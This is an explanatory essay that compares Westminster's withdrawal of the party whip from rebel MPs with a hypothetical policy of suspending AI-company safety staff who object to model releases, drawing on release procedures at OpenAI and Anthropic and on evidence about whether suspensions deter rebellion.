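# Losing the whip as a model for AI companies: suspending safety staff who object to releases

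## Losing the whip and the proposed parallel in AI companies

Losing the whip is the British term for suspension from a parliamentary party. A party may suspend a Member of Parliament (MP) who votes against its instructions on an important matter. The MP keeps their seat and vote but sits as an independent until the party lifts the suspension.

AI companies seem to have a somewhat similar discipline problem. They employ people to judge whether a new model is dangerous, and some of those people will sometimes think the company should hold back a model it is about to release. Managers still have to decide, and they may worry that a few determined opponents could stall every launch. A company could conceivably suspend or reassign safety staff who oppose a release, much as a Westminster party suspends a rebel. The idea is hypothetical, and whether it would make releases safer or more dangerous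 depends a good deal on what the company punishes.

### Three meanings of "whip"

A whip is an MP or member of the House of Lords whom a party appoints to get its members to vote, and to vote the way the leadership wants. UK Parliament traces the name to the "whipper-in" of eighteenth-century hunting, the huntsman's assistant who drove straying hounds back to the pack. The government has 27 whips, according to *Whips*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank. Whips press MPs to follow the party, but they also report the worries of ordinary MPs to the leadership, and the chief whip advises the cabinet on whether a bill is likely to pass. Anne Milton, a former deputy chief whip, described the job as a "cross between a management lackey and a union shop steward".

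The whip is also the written instruction to MPs on how to vote. The party underlines each item once, twice or three times according to its importance. One line requests attendance, two lines mean it is "necessary", and three mean it is "essential", so defying a three-line whip is a serious matter. On questions of conscience, such as assisted dying, parties sometimes issue no instruction and allow a free vote.

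"The whip" also means membership of the parliamentary party, which is what an MP loses when the party withdraws it. This is effectively an expulsion, though the party may restore the whip at any time. According to the Institute for Government, parties usually withdraw the whip because an MP has broken a three-line whip, as in the suspensions of July 2025, or has been accused of serious misconduct. Parties therefore use the same penalty for dissent and misconduct, and an AI company that copied it would have to distinguish between the two.

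### What a safety team does, and who decides on a release

A safety team assesses a model's dangers and advises on whether and how to release it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, gave a plain description of one such group: it existed to work out whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks, and it designed ways to contain them. (The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July 2026 and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team.)

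Much of the work is comparing what a model can do with thresholds the company set in advance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for the gravest risks, counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It has two danger levels: High, which requires adequate safeguards before release, and Critical, which requires them even during development. If OpenAI has not yet specified what safeguards would be adequate for a Critical model, it must halt further development. These findings can therefore cost the company a lot of money. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find previously unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them, even on many well-defended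 systems and without a human directing each step.

The people who make such assessments generally don't decide whether to release the model. Under OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework, a committee of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence. It can recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones. The chief executive or a designee then makes the decision, which the board may reverse. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without the group, which has no power to "filibuster" under the framework. These rules may change, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In a companion document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI commits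 to writing down why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable.

Anthropic's arrangement is similar in outline. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts draft a report on the risks of the company's models, and colleagues comment on its weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. They then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the risk. At Google DeepMind, a Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google (2026).

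### Objecting, whistleblowing, leaking and resigning

An objection is a staff member's statement, made inside the company, that a release should be stopped, delayed or changed. It is in good faith if the person believes it on reasonable grounds, even if it later proves wrong. It is opportunistic if the person makes it for reputation, advantage or obstruction, whatever they believe about the danger. Managers are poorly placed to judge motive, because two people could send identical memos, one in good faith and the other to block a rival's project.

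Whistleblowing means reporting danger or wrongdoing to someone inside or outside the organisation who can act on it. Leaking means passing confidential material to people the company hasn't authorised to have it. Resigning ends the job, but doesn't warn anyone unless the person tells someone why they left.

These acts can overlap. An engineer who tells the release committee that its tests missed a biological risk is objecting. If the engineer discovers that a colleague falsified the tests and tells a board member, that is whistleblowing. Giving the results to a newspaper is a leak, though perhaps one with a whistleblower's purpose. People can also disagree about which of these has happened. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, the company cited mishandled sensitive information, while the researchers said they were fired for their commitment to safety, according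 to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Company rules cover some of these acts more explicitly than others. OpenAI allows any employee to raise concerns about violations of its framework or how the company carries it out. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports of noncompliance with its policy and promises to protect those who make them from retaliation. It also promises not to use non-disparagement terms, which forbid criticism of the company, to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. But an employee who thinks Anthropic followed every step of its policy and still reached the wrong answer has no noncompliance to report. That employee can object in comments on the draft risk report, and the board will see those comments, but the promise about retaliation covers reports of noncompliance and does not clearly extend to this kind of disagreement.

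### The parallel, part by part

The proposal matches each element of the parliamentary penalty with something in a company:

| At Westminster | In an AI company |
|---|---|
| The parliamentary party | The company |
| The party line, as the written whip gives it | The release decision |
| A rebel vote | An objection |
| Suspension from the parliamentary party | Removal from the safety role, by suspension, reassignment or dismissal |

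The weakest part of the parallel is the match between a rebel vote and a safety employee's objection. A vote counts towards the result whether or not it persuades anyone, and enough rebels can defeat a government. If the chief executive reads an objection and disagrees with it, the release goes ahead.

Oxford University Press' *Web links*, a page for students, describes a vote against the party as the ultimate show of dissatisfaction and says MPs often criticise the party beforehand, in private or in public. When MPs lose the whip over policy, it is usually because of how they voted. A company that suspended a researcher for advising against a release would be punishing something closer to an MP's private criticism. The nearest corporate equivalent of a rebel vote is a refusal by someone whose approval the company needs, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, and few safety staff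 have that power.

MPs also know the party line before they vote, whereas a safety objection is most useful while the company is still deciding, when there is no decision to defy. A narrower scheme could exempt those early objections and apply only to staff who keep resisting after the decision, for instance by refusing to do work the launch requires. That would be closer to the parliamentary model, although new evidence of danger can also emerge after a decision.

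A suspended MP keeps their seat, their vote and a public platform for criticising the party. An MP who changes party doesn't have to face a by-election either. Chris Skidmore in 2011 and Anthony Mangnall in 2020 each introduced a bill to require one, but neither reached its second reading, according to the Institute for Government's *MPs who change party allegiance*. The consequences tend to come later, because many MPs who leave their party stand down at the next election or lose.

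Suspension would be much harsher for a safety researcher than for an MP, because the researcher has no equivalent of the seat that an MP keeps after losing the whip. Suspension or reassignment can cut off access to the model and the test results, which the researcher would need to find out whether the objection was right. Dismissal ends the salary and may also cost the employee shares that the company has promised but not yet handed over. A former employee can speak in public, but usually still has a duty to protect confidential information.

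Outsiders can also see far more of what happens in Parliament than in an AI company. The party's written instruction is private, but votes are public, and pages such as Ayes and Noes' *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill* (2026) show how each MP voted. Voters and journalists can therefore judge whether the party overreacted. An objection to an AI release is usually confidential, as is most of the evidence behind it, so the public may learn only that someone has left. Colleagues may know more. Anthropic shares its full risk reports with at least 200 employees, and OpenAI lets staff request a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material.

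### Two penalties that point in opposite directions

The parallel so far treats the release decision as the company's equivalent of the party line. A company could instead treat its safety procedure as the line that everyone must follow, and the same kind of penalty would then apply to people who broke the procedure rather than to those who objected to a release.

Suppose a company plans to launch a model on Monday, but the safety tests are unfinished. Under a *penalty for objecting*, a tester who writes to management that the launch must wait could lose her role. Suspending safety staff who object to releases is a penalty of this kind, and it enforces the decision to release. The closest alternative is a *penalty for bypassing safety review*, under which a product manager who releases the model before the tests are finished could lose his role. This enforces the procedure that is supposed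 to come before the decision. Someone who likes the idea of party discipline in AI companies could favour either penalty.

The two companies' published rules mildly support the alternative. Both OpenAI and Anthropic promise "appropriate and proportional corrective action" when an investigation confirms a breach of their safety policies. Neither commits to removing the person responsible, and neither policy contains a penalty for objecting. But the alternative is limited by the procedure it protects. OpenAI's leaders may release a model against the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, so a chief executive who hears the advice and overrules it has not bypassed the procedure and would not be penalised.

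Supporters of either penalty might defend it as a cure for free-riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit without contributing to it. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the example of a police service. When millions of people fund the police, one person who avoids paying is still protected, and that person's money would have made almost no difference. Each taxpayer can reason the same way, and if enough of them act on it, everyone is less safe.

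The contribution can be restraint as well as money, such as a factory limiting its pollution. In a party, it might be a vote that an MP would rather not cast. In an AI company, it might be a product team's willingness to wait for the tests, or a safety researcher's willingness to accept a decision after losing the argument. People who want to penalize bypassing review would have the product team in mind, and people who want to penalize objecting would have the researcher in mind. But a researcher who objects in good faith may be contributing more than colleagues who share the worry and keep quiet.

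## How losing the whip works and whether it deters rebellion

Westminster parties have suspended rebel MPs for decades, and public voting records give mixed evidence on whether this deters further rebellion. Labour's suspension of seven MPs in July 2024 probably discouraged some MPs from rebelling for a few months. It didn't prevent a much larger revolt a year later, and all seven voted against the government again that summer.

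### From the instruction to the suspension

Parties send out the written whip for every day the Commons sits. On a three-line vote MPs need permission to stay away, and whips rarely give it. Whips can also reward and punish MPs without suspending them. They influence ministerial appointments, allocate offices in Parliament and help fill their party's places on select committees. The Institute for Government also records nastier methods. Jack Straw, later a Labour foreign secretary, recalled a whip throwing him against a wall after he entered the Commons in 1979. In 2022 the Conservative MP William Wragg accused whips of threatening to withdraw investment from the constituencies of colleagues who wanted to oust Boris Johnson. More recent former whips often insist that the job no longer works like that.

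Some rebels know the punishment before they vote. Before a Brexit vote in September 2019, Conservative whips announced that anyone who supported the motion would lose the whip. AOL's *Labour suspends seven rebels who voted to scrap two-child benefit cap* reports that in July 2024 Labour whips spent hours negotiating with MPs who wanted to rebel over child benefits, and that the force of the operation surprised several MPs. Other rebels find out afterwards, as Rachael Maskell did when Labour suspended her in July 2025. She got an unexpected call two weeks after the main vote, according to Maddox's *The inside story of how Starmer seized back control of Labour*.

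The standing orders of the Parliamentary Labour Party (PLP), the organisation to which Labour's MPs belong, give the chief whip the power to suspend MPs, but the leader may well make the decision. One of Maddox's sources claimed that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, planned the 2025 suspensions at his country residence with the chief whip and his chief of staff. According to the source, they knew they couldn't suspend everyone who had rebelled, so they went through the list and picked a few.

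The code of conduct in the standing orders sets penalties ranging from a verbal reprimand for a minor breach to suspension for allegations that the whips consider "sufficiently serious", according to LabourList's *Revealed* (2025). An accused MP had the right to address the next meeting of the PLP's executive committee before any penalty took effect. In spring 2025 party officials proposed to abolish that right and to let the chief whip suspend MPs under party investigation. MPs accused them of rushing the changes through, and the officials extended the consultation. If the right to a hearing still existed that July, it is hard to reconcile with Maskell's account of learning in a short meeting that she had been suspended.

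MPs who lose the whip have little scope to appeal. The Campaign for Labour Party Democracy, a group on the left of the party, complained in *Let's Make the Parliamentary Labour Party Accountable to Conference* (2021) that Labour's annual conference, which makes the party's rules, received no report on discipline in the parliamentary party and had no say over it. The group wanted delegates to be able to confirm or cancel a suspension, but would have left the chief whip's power to suspend in place.

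### What an MP loses, and for how long

Evidence to a UK parliamentary committee suggested that independents have broadly the same rights and opportunities in the Commons as party members, though they may need more support to use them. Committee places are one exception, because the party whips largely decide who gets them. In a 1995 debate (Hansard, *HC Deb 11 January 1995 vol 252 cc157-201*), a Labour MP told ministers that nine Conservatives without the whip had a "remote" chance of sitting on the committees that examine bills.

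The bigger loss is the right to stand again for the party. Labour's 2022 rule book gave sitting MPs a route to reselection only if they belonged to the Parliamentary Labour Party. According to *Suggested Changes to the Labour Party Rule Book*, a set of proposals from that year, the chief whip could therefore end an MP's Labour career by withdrawing the whip, even if the party's disciplinary process had not barred them from standing. The Conservatives have had a similar rule since their defeat in 1997.

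The same suspension can therefore do an MP very little harm or a great deal, depending on when it comes. A rebel who loses the whip in the first month of a parliament has years to win it back. Before the 2024 election, PoliticsHome's *Rebel Labour MPs Face Final Warning Over Breaking Ranks With Party Line* reported that new suspensions would probably be final and that Labour would choose other candidates for those seats.

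The Guardian explained in 2025 that a suspension usually lasts for a set period, after which the party reviews it. The review doesn't guarantee a return. Labour suspended seven rebels for six months in July 2024, but a year later only four of them were back. John McDonnell and Apsana Begum were still sitting as independents, and Zarah Sultana left the party in July 2025. The four MPs suspended that month had no fixed term and returned in November.

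In 2018 Theresa May restored the whip to two MPs who faced allegations of sexual misconduct, shortly before Conservative MPs voted on whether to keep her as leader. The Institute for Government notes that a party may investigate such allegations before it restores the whip, but doesn't have to.

Parties also have milder penalties. In July 2025 Labour took trade envoy posts away from three rebels. Trade envoys are unpaid and help the government promote trade with particular countries or regions. The BBC's *Starmer stamps authority with MP suspensions, but risks appearing vindictive* quotes one MP calling it the "greatest sacking of a role with no salary I have ever known". MPs who miss a vote without permission can expect a warning and may lose small privileges.

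### Conscience and free votes

The PLP's rules have at times made limited room for conscience. In 1952 the party adopted a clause that let members abstain "on matters of known, deeply held, personal, conscientious conviction". Janus (1952), a columnist in The Spectator, pointed out that the conviction had to be "known", so an MP could not first claim one on the day of a difficult vote. In November 1959 Labour's leaders proposed replacing the standing orders with a general resolution. Members would have more freedom to abstain on religious and moral questions, but voting against the party would still get them into trouble with the whips, according to Papers Past's *Labour Party in Britain*, a contemporary newspaper report.

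Conscience therefore entitled an MP to abstain but not to vote against the party. It is unclear whether the current standing orders keep a clause like this. Even MPs have had trouble consulting them. During the 2025 dispute, two LabourList sources alleged that the old code of conduct had disappeared from the internet, and MPs reportedly could not take paper copies out of the briefing room.

Free votes offer MPs more protection, because the party gives no instruction for them to break. Ministers may also vote as they like. In June 2025 the Commons approved a bill to legalise assisted dying by 314 votes to 291, and Labour MPs backed it by 224 to 160, according to LabourList's *Assisted dying approved at third reading* (2025). Nobody lost the whip over it. But the leadership decides which votes are free, so an MP who objects to a welfare cut on grounds of conscience gets no such exemption.

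MPs tend to vote with their party even when nobody makes them. In a 1997 vote on fox hunting, 99% of the Labour MPs who took part supported a ban and 94% of the Conservatives opposed it, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Assisted Dying*. Party is still the best predictor of how a representative will vote on most questions of conscience, according to the Constitution Society's *Free votes*. Deterrence is hard to measure because a good deal of party unity is simply agreement, and most MPs who obey the whip would probably have voted the same way without it.

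### The Conservative suspensions of 1994 and 2019

The Maastricht rebels were Conservative MPs who opposed the treaty that created the European Union. They had unusual power because John Major's government had a majority of only 21 after the 1992 election. At second reading, 22 of them voted against the bill to put the treaty into British law. The government got the treaty through in 1993, after making one vote a question of confidence. The rebels carried on, and in November 1994 eight of them defied Major on a bill about payments to the European budget and lost the whip. A ninth, Richard Body, gave it up voluntarily.

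Withdrawing the whip did not settle the Conservative Party's argument over Europe. John Major called a leadership election in 1995 to reassert his authority and won, but his party went on fighting over the issue until it lost the 1997 general election badly.

In September 2019 Boris Johnson's government threatened to withdraw the whip from Conservative MPs who backed a motion to let the Commons control its own timetable for a day. The motion was meant to make time for a bill that would stop Britain leaving the EU without a deal. Twenty-one Conservatives, including two former chancellors of the exchequer, voted for the motion anyway. Suspending them cost the government its majority, and the bill became law six days after the vote.

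On 29 October, with an election approaching, Johnson restored the whip to ten of the 21. Four of the ten stood as Conservatives in December and kept their seats, and the other six stood down. Of the remaining eleven, six did not stand, and five, including the former deputy chief whip Anne Milton, ran as independents or Liberal Democrats and lost.

In 2019, 21 Conservative MPs rebelled despite an explicit threat of severe punishment. They thought the issue was worth sacrificing a career for, and some were already near the end of theirs. It is impossible to know how many other Conservatives would have joined them without the threat, because the voting record doesn't show which MPs considered rebelling and decided against it.

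### Labour's suspensions of 2024 and 2025

Labour suspended seven of its MPs within three weeks of winning the 2024 election. They had voted for a Scottish National Party amendment to abolish the two-child benefit cap, which stopped most parents from claiming certain benefits for a third or later child. The government won by 363 votes to 103, so the rebels had no chance of defeating it. More than 40 other Labour MPs did not vote, The London Economic reported, although some had permission to be away.

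This broke with the party's habits. No Labour MP had lost the whip for voting against the party between 1968 and 2024, according to *The Labour Suspensions Are Abnormal and Immoral* (2025), an attack on the policy in the left-wing magazine Tribune. Tony Blair's chief whip once suggested suspending Jeremy Corbyn, a persistent rebel, but Blair thought the party could "tolerate that level of difference", according to The Independent. The Guardian's *Keir Starmer withdrew the whip from more of his own backbenchers* (2026) counted 30 withdrawals under Starmer, 11 under Corbyn and 6 under Blair. These totals include withdrawals for misconduct.

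The 2025 revolt was over a bill to cut disability and sickness benefits by £5 billion a year. Reports differ on how many MPs rebelled, partly because they count different things. Self (2026), in *How Keir Starmer’s 2025 welfare rebels responded to the Milburn review*, and Maddox both report that 49 Labour MPs voted against the bill on 1 July at its second reading, when the Commons votes on the principle of a bill.

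The best figure for the main revolt is 49. A wider group of 128, including two of the MPs suspended in 2024, either voted against the bill or signed an amendment to block it. Eight days after the second reading, 35 Labour MPs defied the government on a narrower question, a clause to protect eligibility for the main disability benefit. TheyWorkForYou's public record of that vote, *House of Commons* (2025), lists them by name.

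The government had already given way on much of the bill. It scaled back the cuts during days of negotiation, and 90 minutes before the vote it postponed its changes to the disability benefit until after a review. On 16 July it suspended four of the 49: Maskell, Neil Duncan-Jordan, Chris Hinchliff and Brian Leishman. Three others lost their trade envoy posts.

A party source told LabourList that the four MPs had committed "repeated breaches of party discipline" (*War of words as 7 Labour MPs suspended or sanctioned*, 2025). Tribune reported the phrase as "persistent breaches". Hinchliff, for example, had led a revolt over planning law, and Duncan-Jordan had been an early critic of cuts to pensioners' fuel payments. Starmer told the BBC, "we have to deal with people who repeatedly break the whip".

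Maskell's case is probably the most interesting for anyone designing a similar penalty at work. She said she had raised her concerns through the proper channels, writing to Starmer a couple of times, speaking to ministers and writing to the chief whip, and that none of them indicated she might be punished. Her amendment to block the bill was, by her account, identical to one that Meg Hillier, a senior Labour MP, had withdrawn after the first concessions. Hillier kept the whip. Maskell told the BBC that the chief whip had been "very clear" that she was suspended for her work on the disability reforms, but the party's stated reason was a pattern of rebellion.

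This is Maskell's own account. A letter to the chief whip has never excused an MP from a three-line vote, so Labour could reasonably answer that it punished her for her votes rather than her letters. But her colleagues could see that she had given the leadership plenty of notice and still fared worse than 45 others who voted the same way.

The party never explained how it chose the four. Maddox found that Labour MPs commonly thought they were "loners" without a base of support, and one MP said that more prominent left-wingers could just as easily have been on the list. The voting records lend this some support. Richard Burgon and Imran Hussain, who had lost the whip in 2024 and got it back, voted against the government at least twice in July 2025 but were not among the four.

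Other Labour MPs thought the suspensions were overdue, and critics in the party in effect accused the rebels of free-riding. One MP argued in PoliticsHome's *Labour MPs cannot repeatedly rebel, cause our party political damage* that Hinchliff and Duncan-Jordan had been naive to expect no consequences, and that the party had not suspended them merely for voting against the party line. A member of Labour's national executive told LabourList that voting with the whip was a "bare minimum requirement" for anyone elected as a Labour candidate.

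### Did suspension deter anyone?

The case for deterrence rests mainly on a vote in September 2024, seven weeks after Labour suspended seven rebel MPs. Labour had decided to stop paying the winter fuel allowance to most pensioners, which was very unpopular, and the Conservatives forced a vote to block the change. Only one Labour MP, Jon Trickett, voted with them, and it looked as if the suspensions had deterred the others.

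| Vote | Labour MPs voting against their government | What the party did |
|---|---|---|
| Lone-parent benefits, December 1997 | 47 | Suspended nobody |
| Two-child benefit cap, July 2024 | 7 | Suspended all seven |
| Winter fuel payments, September 2024 | 1 | Warned MPs who stayed away without permission |
| Welfare bill, second reading, July 2025 | 49 | Suspended four and took trade envoy posts from three |

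On the day of the winter fuel vote, the political scientist Philip Cowley wrote in PoliticsHome's *Keir Starmer's iron fist makes sense now* that he thought the hard line was working in the short term. He expected fewer rebels than usual and "a lot of abstentions that might otherwise have been cross-votes". Many Labour MPs did stay away. Walker (2024), in *Labour MPs who missed vote warned by whips*, reports that the whips warned those absent without permission and withheld possible privileges from them, which one MP called "feudal".

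The threat still helped the whips if it turned votes against the government into absences, because a government MP who stays away cuts the majority by one, rather than the two lost when that MP votes against. But MPs who stay away have not changed their minds, and the leadership may learn less about how many of them object.

Cowley doubted that the effect would last. He wrote that the MPs to worry about were the larger number who had gone along reluctantly, not the suspended ones. He expected the reluctant MPs to come to resent going along, especially once constituents and local activists started to complain. The welfare revolt ten months later fits that prediction well. It was slightly bigger than the one Blair had faced in December 1997, when 47 Labour MPs opposed a benefit cut. AOL's *Keir Starmer’s show of force sends message to his backbenchers* notes that none of them lost the whip.

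This doesn't prove that the suspensions kept MPs quiet in September 2024, or that resentment made them revolt in July 2025, because too much else changed between the votes. The winter fuel motion came from the Conservatives, and many Labour MPs would hate to be seen voting with them. In September 2024 the new MPs had been in Parliament for about two months and still hoped for government jobs. By the following summer they knew each other better, and senior colleagues were leading the revolt. The disability cuts may also have offended more of them than the winter fuel cut did.

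Joining a revolt is also less risky when the revolt is large. The seven rebels in 2024 were easy to suspend. When more than 120 MPs signed the amendment in 2025, each could reasonably guess that the party would not suspend them all. Fewer than one in ten of those who then voted against the bill lost the whip. A large revolt might also defeat the government, which makes joining it more worthwhile. The threat of suspension may therefore deter a few isolated MPs but fail when many object.

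Comparisons over longer periods have similar problems. Cowley, who has long studied backbench revolts with Mark Stuart, counted how many times at least one Labour MP defied a Labour government. There were 84 occasions between 1945 and 1951, 110 between 1964 and 1970, 317 between 1974 and 1979, and more than 700 under Blair and Gordon Brown. Blair and Brown governed for thirteen years, so their yearly rate was roughly the same as in the 1970s.

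Conservative MPs also became more rebellious, even though their party did suspend people, so the long period in which Labour suspended nobody over a vote may not explain this rise. Cowley sees a general increase in MPs' independence since the 1950s, when two sessions passed without any government MP voting against the party line.

Other research suggests that career prospects strongly influence whether MPs rebel. Giacomo Benedetto and Simon Hix's *The Rejected, the Ejected, and the Dejected* (2007) found that Labour MPs were more likely to rebel if they had lost a government job or had never got one. Christopher Kam's *Party Discipline and Parliamentary Politics* (2009), which compares Britain with other Westminster-style parliaments, treats promotion as one of the main ways leaders keep MPs loyal, alongside punishment and the loyalty that members acquire over time. These studies don't isolate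 the effect of suspension, but they help explain whom it might deter. An ambitious new MP has much more to lose than a veteran with no hope of office. An analysis of the 2025 suspensions carried by Radio Royal said that MPs who expect to lose their seats anyway also have less to lose.

Six months or more without the whip evidently didn't make the seven MPs suspended in 2024 obedient either. By July 2025 Burgon, Hussain, Ian Byrne and Rebecca Long-Bailey had the Labour whip back. Burgon, Hussain and Byrne then voted against a ban on the protest group Palestine Action, according to PoliticsHome, and a week later Burgon, Hussain and Long-Bailey supported the clause on disability benefits. McDonnell, Begum and Sultana supported it too, as independents. But the seven were hardly typical, since Labour had suspended them for being the only ones willing to rebel. The penalty might work much better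 on MPs who saw others suspended.

By spring 2026 the threat of losing the whip didn't seem to be working especially well on Labour MPs either. On 28 April the Commons voted on whether to refer Starmer to the Committee of Privileges to investigate whether he had misled MPs about appointing Peter Mandelson as ambassador to Washington. TheyWorkForYou's *House of Commons* (2026) gives the text of the motion. Labour imposed a three-line whip against it. The Redditch Standard's *Starmer blocks inquiry after whipping MPs to defeat investigation* reports that fifteen Labour MPs defied the whip and another 53 abstained, some of them apparently in protest.

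This evidence supports at most a modest, short-lived deterrent effect. Suspension probably discourages some MPs from rebelling openly when the group of rebels is small and they still have careers to protect. It has repeatedly failed to stop MPs who feel strongly and have many colleagues rebelling with them.

### What became of the policies

The government abandoned or largely reversed several of the policies that the suspended Labour MPs had opposed. It reversed much of the winter fuel cut in 2025, and it shelved the main disability cuts before the MPs who had opposed them lost the whip. *Why Keir Starmer has purged Labour rebels again* (Eaton, 2025) reports that by July 2025 Starmer was privately describing abolishing the two-child cap as his personal priority. In its November 2025 budget, the government announced that it would scrap the cap from April 2026, less than two years after suspending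 seven MPs who had voted to do the same.

The rebels' supporters emphasised these reversals. John McTernan, a former adviser to Blair, said that Labour was suspending Maskell for "being right about policy". Labour punished MPs for positions that its own leaders later adopted, or had already partly adopted, so losing the whip is weak evidence of the quality of an MP's argument.

These reversals don't show that the MPs were right on the merits, because a government may drop a sound policy that is unpopular or that it can't find the votes for. They also don't show that the suspended MPs brought about the change. On disability benefits, the 128 Labour MPs who signed or voted against the bill had far more influence together than any four of them. Some suspended rebels lost, as the Conservative rebels did when the Maastricht treaty became British law. A party may also accept that a policy should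 go eventually but want its MPs to wait until it can afford the change, which was roughly Labour's position on the two-child cap in 2024.

### Andy Burnham's promise

Andy Burnham, who replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, had criticised the suspensions in September 2025, when he was mayor of Greater Manchester. He complained of a "climate of fear" in the party and asked how an MP could lose the whip for trying to protect disability benefits (*Andy Burnham criticises ‘climate of fear’ in Labour*, 2025). In July 2026 he wrote to all Labour MPs and promised never to use party discipline to "stifle debate". He said MPs should raise problems "without fear or favour" and the whips' office should be "our HR department" (Mahmood, 2026, *Andy Burnham writes letter to all Labour MPs promising a major overhaul*).

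Burnham's promise is vague. An MP who criticises a bill in a meeting is debating it, but Burnham did not say what would happen to one who votes against it on a three-line whip, as the MPs who lost the whip under Starmer did. *Reforming the whip* (2026), by mySociety, the charity that runs TheyWorkForYou, proposed that parties put in writing how they treat rebels. A party could say openly that persistent rebels are less likely to become ministers, and rule out suspension, intimidation and threats to constituency funding as punishments for how an MP votes.

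The Spectator Australia (2026) raised a different objection, arguing that whips should not be an HR department at all because MPs can't safely confide in the people whose job is to get their votes. It saw the whips' existing responsibility for MPs' welfare as one of the things already wrong with the Commons.

Burnham has so far changed personnel more than rules. His chief whip, Anneliese Midgley, had been an MP for only two years and had signed the amendment against the welfare bill, though she did not join the later revolt over disability benefits. Self found that by mid-November 2026 another signatory was in the cabinet and one was a minister of state. Four more of the rebels were junior ministers, one was a whip and 13 were parliamentary private secretaries, the unpaid assistants to ministers. BuDS, a disability organisation that opposes the new assisted dying bill, says Burnham also gave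 ministers and backbenchers a free vote on it. Ayes and Noes records that the Commons voted on the bill on 11 September.

In *Fixing relations with MPs will require more than warm words*, McKee and Lilly welcomed the change of tone but doubted that it would last without changes to how Parliament works. They pointed out that MPs hear from constituents when a policy is failing, so a prime minister who listens to MPs gets an early warning. They suggested regular channels between departments and backbenchers, and more control for MPs over what the Commons debates. Without such changes, they argued, the new tone depends on Burnham's personality and the instructions he gives his team. His appointments may also limit rebellion in a more traditional way, since ministers normally have to vote with the government.

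## Free-riding in parties and in safety teams

Party leaders can fairly argue that some rebels are free-riders, because a party's unity helps all its MPs, including those who vote against the party. This argument partly applies to AI companies, where someone who opposes every launch might gain a reputation for integrity while colleagues do the work of making the launches safe. But keeping quiet about a danger can also be free-riding, and in a safety team it is probably the more serious kind.

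### What party members share

Most British voters choose a party rather than a person, so a party's reputation affects all its candidates. Cox and McCubbins, in *Setting the Agenda*, a book about the US House of Representatives, compare this reputation to a brand name. A good legislative record improves the brand, which helps the party's candidates win and helps the party keep its majority. Candidates benefit from the brand even if they did nothing to improve it.

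Individual members bear the burdens of party discipline. *Entrenched Leviathans* (Fong, 2023) summarises the argument that members must sometimes vote against their own views or their constituents' wishes, and accept that some bills they care about will never reach a vote. Suppose a government with a majority of 20 proposes an unpopular tax to pay for hospitals. Each of its MPs wants the hospitals but would rather others voted for the tax. An MP who rebels gets grateful letters from constituents and, if the bill passes anyway, the hospitals too. But if eleven MPs rebel and everyone else votes as expected, the government loses the vote.

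A penalty for rebelling makes free-riding less tempting and reassures loyal MPs that colleagues won't leave them to take the blame alone. Voters may benefit too. Emma Burnell, a Labour commentator, argued that they need a "coherent, united and honest front" to know what they are voting for (Burnell (2026), in *Rotten to the core?*).

Burnell still doesn't want Labour to punish disagreement over policy. In September 2026, some people called for the MP Diane Abbott to lose the whip over remarks about NATO and Russia. Burnell (2026) replied in *Dealing with disagreement* that the party should discipline bad conduct but defeat Abbott's argument in public, since throwing her out would only create "a martyr to the cause".

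Cox and McCubbins think a majority party in the House succeeds mainly by keeping bills that would split it from coming to a vote, rather than by punishing members. Winning over reluctant members is important but secondary. Before setting a launch date, AI companies could similarly agree on the tests a model must pass, which would leave less to argue about at the end. But managers could abuse their control over the agenda by keeping awkward questions from the release committee.

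The argument for discipline assumes that leaders use their powers for the common good. Fong points out that some leaders are better at this than others, and that the powers that help them serve the party also help them keep their jobs. A party that gives a new leader a lot of power may therefore get stuck with a bad one. Staff at an AI company don't elect the chief executive, so they would have less protection than MPs against a leader who used suspensions to avoid criticism.

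### Grandstanding in the House of Commons

Grandstanding means taking a position in order to be seen taking it. *Ideology, Grandstanding, and Strategic Party Disloyalty in British Parliament* (Slapin, Kirkland and colleagues, 2017) argues that grandstanding is easiest for MPs whose party is in government. They can vote against a bill that will pass anyway and tell voters that it didn't go far enough. An opposition MP who breaks ranks usually has to side with the government, which makes it hard to demonstrate ideological purity.

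To test this, they compared how the same MPs behaved before and after the changes of government in 1997 and 2010. Their data covered four parliaments with more than 1,200 votes each, and they left out free votes. Following individual MPs helped them rule out the alternative explanation that governing parties have more rebels simply because they are bigger and more varied.

MPs rebelled in under 1% of the votes they cast. Those outside their party's ideological factions rebelled about as often in government as in opposition. Members of the factions, such as Labour's left-wing Socialist Campaign Group and the Thatcherite No Turning Back Group, rebelled about two and a half times as often in government as in opposition. The researchers found a similar pattern when they estimated MPs' ideology from their speeches on welfare.

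Rebels also publicised their dissent. Between 2005 and 2015, when Labour was in government, a typical rebellious Labour MP gave nearly 15% of her speeches in debates where she voted against the party, compared with under 5% when Labour was in opposition. The Conservative Philip Hollobone rebelled in 4.3% of votes in opposition and 19.9% in the next parliament, when his party governed. He and three colleagues published an "Alternative Queen's Speech", which proposed to restore the death penalty and privatise the BBC.

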